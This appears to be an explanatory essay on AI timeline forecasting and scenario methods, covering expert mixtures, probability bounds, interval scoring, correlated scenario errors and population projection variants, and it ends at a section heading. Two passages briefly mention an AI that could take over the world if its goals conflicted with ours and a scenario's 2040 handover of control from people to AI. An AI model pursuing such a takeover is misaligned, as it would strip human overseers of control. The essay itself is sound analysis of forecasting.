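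Asking "what happens next?" at every stage can also miss the most likely ending. Suppose the first choice is between A, with a 60% chance, and B, with a 40% chance. After A the most likely ending has a 40% chance, and after B the most likely ending has a 90% chance. A writer who takes the more likely branch each time will choose A and reach an ending with a probability of 24%, but the most likely ending comes after B and has a probability of 36%. The authors may notice this when they discard the draft and start again, but only if they explore the branches they rejected.

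Kokotajlo's preferred remedy is for people to write more scenarios, so that readers see a branching tree instead of one path. The team held a contest for alternatives to AI 2027 but received only about 15 entries, most of them poor by his account.

### Europe 2031 and policy built on one story

Policymakers read these stories, including Vice President JD Vance, who read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk of writing a scenario may be anchoring on it, and advises people to look for policies that would also work in many other plausible worlds.

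A 2026 dispute over Europe 2031 shows why. This five-year scenario, published by a group of investors, AI researchers and think-tank staff, describes a Europe that fails to secure a strong position in AI and by 2031 must choose between becoming an American protectorate, turning to China and fading into irrelevance. To prevent this, Europe 2031 proposes that Europe host 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2031, built in partnership with American cloud companies in exchange for guaranteed access to the best AI models. It also calls for looser labour protections.

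One critic calculated that, given the growth in demand that the scenario assumes, Europe would need about 55 gigawatts of capacity, compared with about 2 gigawatts today. Running 55 gigawatts continuously would take more electricity per year than Germany used in 2024. The critic shares the authors' sense of urgency but objects that they describe the harm from failing to act if their assumptions are true and leave out the harm from acting if the assumptions are false. That harm could include billions of wasted euros and a deeper dependence on American companies. The critic also reports that officials and experts in closed meetings quickly agreed that Europe needs access to the leading models at any cost. This is one opponent's impression of private conversations, so it is weak evidence of how far the scenario has changed policy.

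The critic's main point still holds. Suppose the programme costs €100 billion and would save Europe €500 billion in a world like the scenario's, but nothing in any other world. The programme is worth doing only if such a world is more than 20% likely. The relevant figure is the combined probability of all futures in which the programme pays off, not the probability of the exact story, so the multiplication argument does not by itself defeat the proposal. But someone has to estimate that combined probability, and a single scenario without probabilities doesn't provide it.

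### AI 2040: a recommendation instead of a prediction

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five others published a new scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which they call "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040.

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the method in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The story starts from a situation much like that of AI 2027. The authors stipulate that the United States makes good decisions from then on, while everyone else behaves believably and tries to thwart the United States when they have reason to. The authors therefore had to work out why China would sign an agreement to regulate AI jointly and how each country could detect cheating. They also sketched some alternative plans, though one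 author said in a discussion of AI 2040 that these were less detailed and that he left their endings ambiguous.

Most of AI 2040 is therefore closer to a conditional forecast of how events might go if the United States chose this plan. If it never does, nobody can check the later chapters against what happened.

A consultant paid by the project to criticize drafts called the result an "optimistic forecast", somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation. Readers can't easily tell whether the authors included an event because they want it or because they think it is the best that politics will allow. The consultant cited the 2040 handover of control from people to AI systems, which seemed far too abrupt, and recommended removing every date after the US–China agreement. The authors kept the dates. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows soon after the handover "just for narrative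 flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems say they need that long to make it safe. The year in this title, unlike 2027, was never anyone's modal or median forecast.

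## Probability distributions and the dispute over weighting scenarios

A programme like the one in Europe 2031 is worth its cost only if the combined probability of the futures in which it pays off is high enough. A probability distribution provides that figure, but to produce one, a forecaster has to say how likely the slow and fast futures are. The official scenario sets deliberately omit these probabilities.

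### Broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues for wide distributions in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay. People usually argue about whether AI timelines, the time until AI transforms the world, are short or long. Ord thinks most people should take neither side and spread their probability over a wide range of dates.

Ord's main reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a country full of geniuses could exist by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who limits their forecast to a few years around either date must believe that the other side is very unlikely to have the clearer view. Ord considers this unreasonable between equally informed people, since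 each of them turns out to have the less clear view about half the time. The argument is weaker for someone who can point to evidence that the others have missed.

Ord also observes that many experts, including AI 2027's lead author, Kokotajlo, are very unsure themselves. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that equals or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work has its mode in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His probabilities by American presidential term are 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later.

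Ord imagines explaining this to a policymaker, who concludes that it could happen anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside that range. Ord prefers this summary to "4 years", which most listeners would take to mean three to five years.

Ord's own distribution is wider still. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, roughly 2029 to 2126. Some of this width may come from the vague target. One reader objected that the milestones Ord mentions, such as the ability to take over and mass unemployment, are vague and very different from one another. Ord agreed, but replied that a precise, checkable milestone would require a further forecast of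 how it relates to what matters.

A wide distribution also makes revisions to the median look less significant. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an earlier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is an AI so useful for programming that a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than give it up. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that he and Lifland had moved their AGI dates later during 2025 before moving them earlier in 2026. The medians alone show forecasters repeatedly changing their minds, but a change of a year and a half is small compared with an interval more than 20 years wide.

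### How to combine several experts

Ord suggests that one could do much worse than to combine the forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave in 2023. He has in mind a mixture, which is a weighted average of probabilities. If F₁(t), F₂(t) and F₃(t) are the chances that three experts give for AGI arriving by year t, the mixture is

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t)

where the weights w add up to 1. The table shows three invented experts with equal weights.

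| | AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Expert B | 24% | 55% | 80% |
| Expert C | 6% | 21% | 55% |
| Mixture | 30% | 52% | 75% |

The mixture's median is just before 2040, while A's is before 2030 and C's is well after 2040. Raising A's weight from one third to one half, and giving B and C a quarter each, increases the chance of AGI by 2030 from 30% to about 38%.

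Averaging the experts' dates would give a different result from mixing their probability distributions. Suppose one expert is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain it will arrive in 2050. The average date is 2040, which both experts reject. An equally weighted mixture gives 50% to 2030 and 50% to 2050, so it keeps the disagreement.

Variance is a standard measure of spread. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of their means. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts on many questions about AI and found that about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. If the same split held for AGI dates, a mixture would have about twice the variance of a typical expert's distribution, and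 its intervals would be about 40% wider.

But a mixture depends on whose forecasts it includes. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, seem unusually interested in AI. In a 2022 survey, 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions, gave a median chance of only 25% for AGI by 2048. They answered before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their estimates. Experts also read one another's estimates, and if expert B has already moved towards expert A's out of respect for A's judgment, averaging the two counts A's opinion twice. One respondent to Ord's essay tries to avoid this by publishing estimates close to those he would hold if he ignored other people's.

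### What a condition does to a date

In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported new forecasts from the panel that Murphy and colleagues had surveyed. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median expert gives only an 80% chance that it arrives before 2100.

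Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 removes the condition. This gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which moves the median from 2050 to about 2057. The result is approximate, because multiplying the median answers to separate questions doesn't always give the median of the combined answers. The effect on the interval is much larger, because a conventional 80% interval ends where the probability reaches 90%. The probability is only 80% in 2100, so the interval has no upper end this century.

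The 2050 date is therefore a poor comparison for Ord's median of 2038, which has no such condition. Sentinel, a team that forecasts global risks, uses different conditions. It gave a range of 2028 to 2050 for the arrival of superintelligence, with a central estimate of 2039, assuming that neither governments nor AI companies slow development and that no catastrophe occurs.

### The climate dispute

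Climate researchers argued about assigning probabilities to scenarios 25 years ago. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, grouped into four families, each with its own storyline. It assigned no likelihoods and said no scenario was a best guess. It called the scenario groups "equally sound" because each was consistent with its storyline.

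The IPCC also warned readers not to infer probabilities from the scenarios others had published. It plotted 256 scenarios from its database, and emissions in the middle of the range roughly tripled between 1990 and 2100. But many modellers had used the same older scenario as a reference, so a cluster of similar results might only reflect that shared starting point.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) called for probabilities because policymakers have to know how likely dangerous warming is before they can decide what to do about it. They can't learn that from a range alone. In 2001 the IPCC projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. A reader would put the chance of more than 4.5°C at 30% if they spread probability evenly over that range, but at 17% if they assumed that it peaks in the middle and falls in a straight line to zero at each end.

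In a reply published later that year, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, refused to assign them probabilities. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and observed frequencies, but the twenty-first century cannot be repeated. They added that social and economic variables depend on one another, so a modeller who draws each one separately could combine low birth rates with high infant mortality, or rapid technical progress with no economic growth. They feared that presenting expert opinion as probability would hide uncertainty.

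Their point about dependent variables applies more to careless calculation than to probability itself. A forecaster can give each storyline a probability, then give population or emissions a separate distribution within each storyline. The mixture formula combines these distributions, with storylines in place of experts. Some demographers later did this for population growth. The objection about repeated experiments is harder to answer, because someone still has to judge how much weight each storyline should get.

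In practice, people who needed weights chose their own. Wigley and a co-author (2001) wanted a probability distribution for future warming, noted that the IPCC had assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, and therefore treated 35 of them as equally likely. One of the four scenario families contained 17 of the 40 scenarios, and another contained six. Equal weights for all 40 scenarios would give the larger family a 43% chance and the smaller one 15%. Equal weights for the four families would give each 25%, but the scenario writers had intended neither weighting.

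Granger Morgan and David Keith generalized this point in 2008. They argued that people who use scenarios assign weights whether or not the scenarios come with any, and that they do it badly because a few vivid stories make other futures harder to imagine. A common technical objection to assigning probabilities is that any one exact emissions path has a probability of practically zero. Morgan and Keith replied that the same is true of any exact value of a continuous variable, so forecasters should give probabilities to ranges of outcomes instead. I find this more convincing than the refusal to assign probabilities, at least for scenario sets whose readers have to choose how to spend money. The refusal makes more sense for a workshop in which officials only want to find weaknesses in a plan.

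### Probabilities for AI scenarios and AI risks

The Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to attach weights to AI scenarios shows how easily this can go wrong. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and asked its panel to weight them. A critic objected that respondents could not answer "none of these". Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described would still have to choose it, so 30% for "slow" would mean that this scenario was the best match of the three in 30% of futures, not that its events had a 30% chance of happening. After the criticism, the institute revised its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that presented the panel.

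In June 2024 the OECD told its expert group on AI about an experimental exercise with Hypermind, a forecasting company. The group had identified 21 possible benefits of AI and 38 risks. Its members would estimate the probability of such developments, and the organizers would compare their answers with those of superforecasters. The OECD wanted to see how much its experts disagreed and whether the method was useful for policy. Its 2026 scenarios, however, did not include probabilities.

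In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers estimate probabilities from records of similar events, and astronomers calculate the probability of an asteroid impact from well-tested theory, but there are no similar events or well-tested theory from which to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, and informed people's judgments differ by factors of ten or more.

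Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at estimating very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent disasters, another gives 0.1%, and none of the disasters happens. The chance of this result is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 90% if the second is. A hundred resolved questions therefore favour the second forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, though the forecasts differ by a factor of ten.

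One reply is that a government that declines to spend money on a danger is already acting as if the danger were too unlikely or too small to justify the expense, and an explicit estimate at least lets others challenge that judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to ask for such estimates. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes asking for the probability of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, both from any cause and directly from AI.

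Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an unsupported number will look more authoritative than it is, and that governments need reasons the public can examine before restricting what people do. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates of the risk. People can choose such policies without agreeing on a number, but they still need some agreement on which estimates to take seriously.

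Their argument is also weaker for the dates in Ord's essay than for extinction, because forecasters of AI capabilities can use trends in computing power and test results, and will see many intermediate predictions succeed or fail. That evidence is still limited. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific AGI dates as a weak one, and note that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones.

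### Bounds on a probability

A forecaster can give a lower and an upper bound on a probability instead of one exact number or none at all. In the theory of imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley developed in the early 1990s, these bounds correspond to betting prices. For example, someone might be offered a ticket that pays €100 if AGI arrives by 2035. If they would buy it for at most €10, sell it for no less than €30, and do neither at prices in between, their lower probability is 10% and their upper probability is 30%.

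Sentinel gave a 39% chance, with bounds of 20% and 55%, that the United States would place more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July 2026. Bounds like these could represent disagreement within a team or each forecaster's doubts about their own number, and a reader needs to know which. They are also hard to check, because either outcome is compatible with every probability between 20% and 55%. Only a long series of such forecasts can show whether the events happen about as often as the bounds imply.

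Whether bounds are useful depends on the decision. Suppose a government can prepare for a sudden advance in AI at a cost of 1, and the advance would cause a loss of 20 without preparation and no loss with it. If the probability of the advance is p, preparing prevents an average loss of 20p, so it is worth the cost when 20p is greater than 1, or p is above 5%.

If the probability is between 10% and 30%, preparation costs 1 and saves between 2 and 6 on average, so the government should prepare, and its advisers don't need to agree on the exact figure. If the bounds are 1% and 30%, preparation saves between 0.2 and 6, so the bounds don't settle the choice. The second range is less than one and a half times as wide as the first, but it includes 5%, the probability at which the decision changes.

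The government then needs another way to decide. It could take the midpoint, 15.5%, and prepare, but this turns the bounds back into the single probability that the forecaster didn't want to give. It could also pay for research before deciding. If it thought 1% and 30% equally likely to be right, learning which was correct would save it 0.4 on average, because it could skip preparation if the answer was 1%. But Ord doubts that waiting will help with AI timelines, because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are about to happen.

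The government could also ignore the probabilities and minimize the worst loss. It would then prepare, since a loss of 1 is better than a loss of 20. But it would also prepare if the advance had a one in a million chance, and it would have to do the same for every other disaster someone listed. Sarma and colleagues describe this problem in arguments for early preparation. If AI develops late, the early spending may still have produced useful expertise. But the same reasoning can justify almost any amount of caution, while the harm from caution, such as research prevented by premature rules, is hard to see.

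### Hedging and plans that work in every scenario

A planner who has many options can use probabilities to divide effort among them. Lempert et al. (2004) call the standard method "predict-then-act". Analysts use experts' probabilities to estimate how likely each future is, then rank policies by their average results. Lempert has long argued that this works for well-understood problems but not when experts can't agree on the probabilities. The alternative is to start with a proposed policy, look for conditions in which it fails, and revise it until it performs acceptably in all of them.

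The invented example below compares three plans for a research funder, scored out of 100. The last column assumes a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives early.

| Plan | Value if AI arrives early | Value if AI arrives late | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency projects | 80 | 20 | 32 |
| Long-term projects | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| A mixture of both | 55 | 70 | 67 |

A funder who wants the best average chooses long-term projects, while one who wants at least 50 points in both cases chooses the mixture. The mixture's average is 13 points lower, but choosing it doesn't require estimating the probability of early arrival. If that probability were between about 35% and 67%, both funders would choose the mixture, because it would also have the best average.

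The search for a tolerable plan still depends on which scenarios are in the table. If someone added a future in which AI arrives next month, perhaps no plan would score 50. The funder would then have to accept a lower standard or drop that future as too improbable. Lempert's method still requires judgments of probability, though less precise ones than predict-then-act requires.

Ord prefers to hedge by putting somewhat more effort into the early arrival of transformative AI than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for it. He thinks governments do far too little of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it. He wants them to keep some projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and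 he sees a one in five chance of transformative AI in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

The respondent who tries not to double-count other people's opinions agrees that everyone should have a broad distribution, but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He argues that work aimed at the near future does more good per hour because fewer people are doing it now than will be later, the near future will be more like today, and AI would be more dangerous if it arrived early. He also expects work done for short timelines to be more useful if AI arrives late than work done for long timelines would be if it arrives early.

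Suppose that an hour of work aimed at early arrival is worth k if AI arrives within five years and nothing otherwise, while an hour aimed at late arrival is worth 1 if AI takes longer. With Ord's probability of 20%, the first hour is worth 0.2k on average and the second 0.8, so the first is worth more if k is greater than 4. The respondent gives 50% for the full automation of AI research within five years, and with that figure k only has to be greater than 1. Ord agrees that early work has an advantage because the field is neglected, and that this advantage sometimes outweighs the risk of a long project finishing too late. Two people could share Ord's distribution and still recommend different work if one thought k was 2 and the other 10.

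## Whether several scenarios contain the outcome more often than one

A planner who doesn't want to weight scenarios can still ask for more of them. Three scenarios seem more likely than one to include the actual outcome, and in a narrow sense this is always true.

Suppose a planner publishes a single scenario in which the best AI system has a time horizon of 500 hours at the end of 2027, and counts any outcome within 10% of that as a success. The planner then adds scenarios that end at 60 and 2,000 hours, and counts any outcome between them as a success. Every outcome from 450 to 550 hours also lies between 60 and 2,000, so the range is at least as likely to contain the outcome as the single scenario is, whatever the true probabilities are. Adding a scenario therefore never lowers coverage. Under the forecaster's distribution in the opening example, the probability of success is about 6%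 for the single scenario and about 82% for the range.

The proof applies only when the single scenario lies inside the range. If one team's scenarios run from 60 to 500 hours and another author's only scenario ends at 2,000 hours, an outcome of 1,900 hours is close to the single scenario and far outside the range. A reader choosing between two authors therefore can't assume that the one with more scenarios is less likely to be wrong.

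A range also counts as correct when the outcome falls inside it but matches none of its scenarios. An outcome of 1,000 hours lies between 60 and 2,000, but the events that lead to it may resemble none of the three scenarios, so a department that prepared for all three may still be unprepared.

### The price of width

Nothing in the containment argument limits how wide a range can be, and a wide enough range will contain almost any outcome. Forecasters therefore score intervals on their width and their misses together. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, use the interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is

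score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

A lower score is better, and the second term is zero if the outcome falls inside the interval. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, and each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds 10 to the score.

| Outcome | Score of the interval 4 to 9 | Score of the interval 2 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 + 10 × 1 = 15 | 18 |
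| 12 | 5 + 10 × 3 = 35 | 18 |

The narrow interval misses both outcomes, but it scores better when the outcome is 10 because it is much narrower and misses by only 1. When the outcome is 12, it misses by enough that the wider interval scores better.

The multiplier 2/α gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Raising the upper end of an 80% interval by one unit always adds 1 to the penalty for width, but reduces the penalty for missing by about 10 if the outcome lies above that end. This improves the expected score if the forecaster thinks the chance of such an outcome is above 10%. The same reasoning applies to lowering the lower end, so the best interval leaves a 10% chance beyond each end, which is the conventional 80% interval. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected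 score by reporting what they believe.

A planner can use the same reasoning to decide whether to add another scenario. The forecaster in the opening example gives outcomes above 2,000 hours a 13% chance and outcomes below 60 hours a 5% chance. Adding a more extreme scenario at either end would raise coverage, but by the forecaster's standards, a faster one would improve the range as an 80% interval while a slower one would make it worse.

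Scoring a scenario range requires first giving it a probability, because the score depends on α. If the two intervals in the table were 95% intervals, α would be 0.05 and each unit of a miss would add 40 to the score. With an outcome of 10, the narrow interval would score 45, which is worse than the wide one's score.

The scorer also has to choose the units in advance, because a scorer who already knows the result can pick the units that favour their side. Suppose the horizon turns out to be 500 hours, which falls within both the planning team's range of 60 to 2,000 hours and the forecaster's interval of 100 to 2,500 hours. The team's range scores better in hours because it is narrower, at 1,940 hours against 2,400, but the forecaster's interval is narrower in doublings, at 4.6 against 5.1. Doublings are the more natural unit for a quantity that people expect to grow exponentially.

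Reporting width and coverage separately is still useful because it helps forecasters see which one caused a poor score. The organizers of the M4 competition, a 2018 contest between forecasting methods, ranked prediction intervals by a scaled version of the interval score and also published how far each method's coverage was from its 95% target.

### Scenarios that fail together

Extra scenarios may also widen the range only a little. Suppose the best AI system has a horizon of 40 hours now, and a team writes five scenarios for the next 13 months, in which the horizon doubles every 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 or 4 months. The scenarios end with horizons between about 380 and 670 hours, and the middle one gives 490. If a government stops development after four months, the horizon ends near 86 hours, and all five scenarios are wrong because they all assume that development continues. Adding one scenario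 with a halt would have widened the range far more than the four variations in pace did.

The effect of shared errors can be calculated for a simple case. Suppose five authors each publish a best guess that is equally likely to be too high or too low. If their errors are independent, the outcome falls outside the range of their guesses only when all five are too high or all five are too low. This has a 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, chance of happening, so the range contains the outcome about 94% of the time. Now suppose instead that each author's error is the sum of a part common to all five and a part of their own, both normally distributed.

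| Share of the error variance that all five have in common | Chance that the range contains the outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Half | 67% |
| Nine-tenths | 29% |

The error that all five guesses share moves them in the same direction, so it shifts the range away from the outcome without widening it. When shared error makes up half of the variance, it takes 31 scenarios to reach the 94% chance of containing the outcome that five independent scenarios provide.

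Readers can't judge uncertainty from the spread of published guesses alone. *Assessing Uncertainty from Point Forecasts* (Gaba, Popescu and Chen, 2019) presents a model that turns several experts' point forecasts into a distribution. The model adjusts the spread of the forecasts to match the real uncertainty, using a factor that depends on how strongly the forecasts are correlated.

The table applies to authors who each write what they most expect. A team that writes contrasting scenarios can do better by looking for an assumption that all its drafts share and writing a scenario in which that assumption is false. But the team has to notice the assumption, and outside reviewers are more likely to help if they don't share it. The official AI scenario sets provide only a weak check on one another's assumptions, because their contributors overlap.

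### Several variables at once

Most scenario sets describe more than one quantity, and the UK government's set varies six. Suppose the range for each of six variables has an 80% chance of containing the outcome, and the variables are independent. The chance that all six ranges contain their outcomes is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. To raise that chance to 80%, each range would need about a 96% chance of containing its outcome. The probabilities of the events in a single long scenario multiply in the same way, which makes the scenario unlikely.

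Real variables are seldom independent. If all six ranges miss in the same futures, joint coverage is 80%. If the misses overlap as little as possible, it can be zero, because six 20% chances add up to 120%, enough for at least one range to miss in every future. Knowing each range's coverage therefore tells us little about joint coverage. In AI, better systems probably lead to wider use, so a surprise in capability would often come with a surprise in adoption. That would put joint coverage above the 26% for independent variables, but working out how far above requires estimating the correlations.

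Whether low joint coverage matters depends on the decision. A ministry that only needs to know how much electricity data centres will use can look at one range. One planning for unemployment needs the ranges for capability, adoption and job losses all to contain the actual outcomes, because an error in any of the three could make its plan too small.

### High and low population variants

Scenario writers often produce an extreme case by setting every input high or every input low at once. Suppose a demographer has 80% intervals for the populations of two countries, and the errors are independent, normal and equally large. Adding the two lower ends together and the two upper ends together gives a span that contains the total population 93% of the time, because an overestimate for one country often offsets an underestimate for the other. An 80% interval for the total would be 71% as wide. With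 four such countries, the span would contain the total 99% of the time.

The calculation also applies to multiplied quantities, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A modeller might multiply a high estimate of computing power growth by a high estimate of algorithmic improvement, then do the same with two low estimates. If the low and high estimates for each quantity form an 80% interval, and the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with the same spread, the resulting range has an unintended coverage of 93%.

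The United Nations publishes a medium projection of population with a high and a low variant, which around 2000 differed only in their assumptions about fertility. The US National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), an expert panel's review of world population forecasts, argues that such variants can't be given a consistent probability, because the high variant assumes high fertility in every country and every year, and the low variant assumes low fertility throughout. In earlier UN forecasts, however, the errors for different regions were almost uncorrelated, with a median correlation of 0.08.

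To estimate how wide the ranges should have been, the panel fitted a statistical model to the errors in four earlier UN forecasts and ran 10,000 simulations to put 95% intervals around the 1998 forecast. The table shows each range's width after 50 years as a percentage of the medium projection.

| Population | UN high–low range | Panel's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 13 large countries | 31% | 73% |
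| Median of 10 regions | 32% | 45% |
| World | 32% | 22% |

The UN range has almost the same width at every level, from single countries to the world, while the panel's intervals are narrower for larger groups of countries because errors in different countries cancel. A reader who took the UN variants for 95% intervals would be far too confident about a typical country and not confident enough about the world. The panel's intervals are uncertain too, since they are based on at most four past errors per country for each forecast length, and the panel assumed that future errors would resemble past ones.

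The panel compared the variants from nine rounds of UN projections, published since 1960, with actual populations from 1965 to 1995. The range for the world contained the actual figure in 70% of cases, about half the time for projections of 5 or 10 years and almost every time for projections of 15 years or more. The ranges for seven regions contained it less than 20% of the time over 5 years and about 40% of the time over 20 years or more. Year-to-year fluctuations tend to cancel over a long period, so a range that is wide enough for the long run can be too narrow for the next few years.

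The way a scenario combines its assumptions also determines which quantities look uncertain. For its highest projection of the United States population, the Census Bureau combined high fertility and high immigration with low mortality, which gave a wide range for total population but a narrow one for the ratio between working-age people and people over 65. In its 1992 projections for 2050, the number of working-age people varied by 26% in either direction and the number of people over 65 by 27%, but the ratio varied by only 3% because the two numbers rose and fell together. The Social Security Administration instead combined high fertility and high immigration with high mortality, which gave a wide range for the ratio and a narrow one for total population. Someone planning pensions, which depend on the ratio, would therefore see less uncertainty in the Census Bureau's projections than in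 the Social Security Administration's, while someone planning housing would see more.

An extreme variant can also be much less likely than readers assume. The UN's low variant had world population declining after 2040. Only 9 of the panel's 10,000 simulations had a lower population in 2050 than in 2030. The panel recommended that forecasters gradually replace variants with methods that give probabilities.

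### Combining experts' intervals

Researchers have tested ways to combine intervals that several people give for the same quantity. The closest equivalent to a scenario range is the envelope, which runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end. The usual alternative is to average the lower ends and the upper ends separately.

Suppose one expert gives an interval of 10 to 20 and another gives 30 to 40. The envelope, which runs from the lowest bound to the highest, is 10 to 40. Averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds gives 20 to 30. If the outcome is 25, both combined intervals contain it, though neither expert's does. If the outcome is 15, the first expert's interval and the envelope contain it, but the average doesn't. The envelope contains the outcome whenever any expert's interval does, while the average can miss it but stays as narrow as a typical expert's interval.

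Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, compared several methods of combining intervals, using data from earlier experiments. In one experiment, 33 traders at a German bank and 62 students gave 90% intervals for 20 quantities, such as the length of the Orinoco and the number of pharmacies in Germany. Individuals' intervals contained the answer only 33% of the time for general knowledge and 22% for economics and finance. Averaging the intervals of larger groups raised coverage slowly, and it never came close to 90%. The envelope's coverage rose to 100%, but its intervals became so wide that Park and Budescu consider them uninformative.

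A proposed compromise takes the lower quartile of the lower ends and the upper quartile of the upper ends, which drops the most extreme quarter of opinions on each side. In an experiment, 25 students gave 80% intervals for 48 quantities, such as car prices and the earnings of films. The quartile method's intervals contained the true value 81.5% of the time in groups of eight and 83% of the time in groups of 16, while intervals made by averaging never did so more than 65% of the time.

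The quartile method worked well because these people were badly overconfident. In another experiment, graduate students were less overconfident, and their 90% intervals for share prices contained the outcome 82% of the time. The quartile method therefore overcorrected, producing intervals that contained the outcome more than 90% of the time. The envelope for groups of eight contained it 99.4% of the time. Taking either the average or the median of each end came closest to 90%.

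Professional forecasters showed a similar pattern. Park and Budescu describe an early version of a study by Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler in which 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage gave 90% intervals for five quantities up to three months ahead. The envelope of 20 analysts' intervals contained the outcome nearly every time, while averaged intervals were still too narrow. The published version, *Combining Interval Forecasts* (2017), concludes that the best method depends on how overconfident the forecasters are and how strongly their forecasts depend on one another.

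An envelope's coverage also depends on how many people contribute. Each new contributor can widen it but never narrow it, so 20 forecasters usually produce a wider envelope than five, even if none of the 20 is less sure than the original five. A scenario team that adds authors and publishes the full span will appear to have become more uncertain just because it has grown.

Experts' intervals can leave out much of what the group knows, which the experts would have to discover by talking to each other. Suppose two experts each see the toss of a different coin, and the outcome is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Each expert thinks both outcomes are equally likely and gives an interval from 0 to 1, though together they know the answer. Song, Wang and Kong (2026) use this example in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics* to prove a limit on combining intervals when the outcome must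 lie between known bounds. If the experts' information can be related in any way, no rule for turning their intervals into a single best estimate has a better worst case than always guessing the midpoint of the bounds. Song and colleagues then rule out such examples by assuming that an expert's information never becomes more valuable because others have contributed theirs. Even under this assumption, 80% intervals are too wide for any rule to improve on the midpoint in the worst case. These results concern the worst case rather than average performance, so they are no reason to ignore experts whose errors have partly cancelled in the past.

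The interval score, unlike coverage figures, can show whether the envelope's extra width was worth having. Taylor and Taylor applied it to 36 teams' forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in the United States, made one to four weeks ahead in the spring and summer of 2020. The table gives the average scores, in deaths, for 95% intervals.

| Method | 22 states with the fewest deaths | 25 states in the middle | Four worst-hit states and the whole country |
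|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each end | 85 | 570 | 13,598 |
| Average of each end | 175 | 948 | 11,872 |
| Envelope | 843 | 4,604 | 21,072 |

At 95%, each death by which an interval misses the outcome adds a 40-point penalty, so intervals that are too narrow can score very badly. The envelope still scored far worse than the average or the median in every group. In the first two groups, the outer ends of the median and average intervals were already in about the right place, so the envelope's extra width helped very little.

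In the worst-hit group, the upper ends of the median and average intervals were both too low, so wider intervals could help. Taylor and Taylor got the best score there, 11,123, by discarding the lowest fifth of the upper ends and the highest fifth of the lower ends, then averaging the rest. This widened the intervals less than the envelope did.

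## The record of ranges in climate, energy and forecasting experiments

Some published ranges for emissions and energy are now old enough to compare with what happened. The world's carbon dioxide emissions have mostly stayed within the projected ranges for three decades, while the scenario ranges in a leading American energy forecast contained only about one outcome in seven.

### Emissions scenarios since 1990

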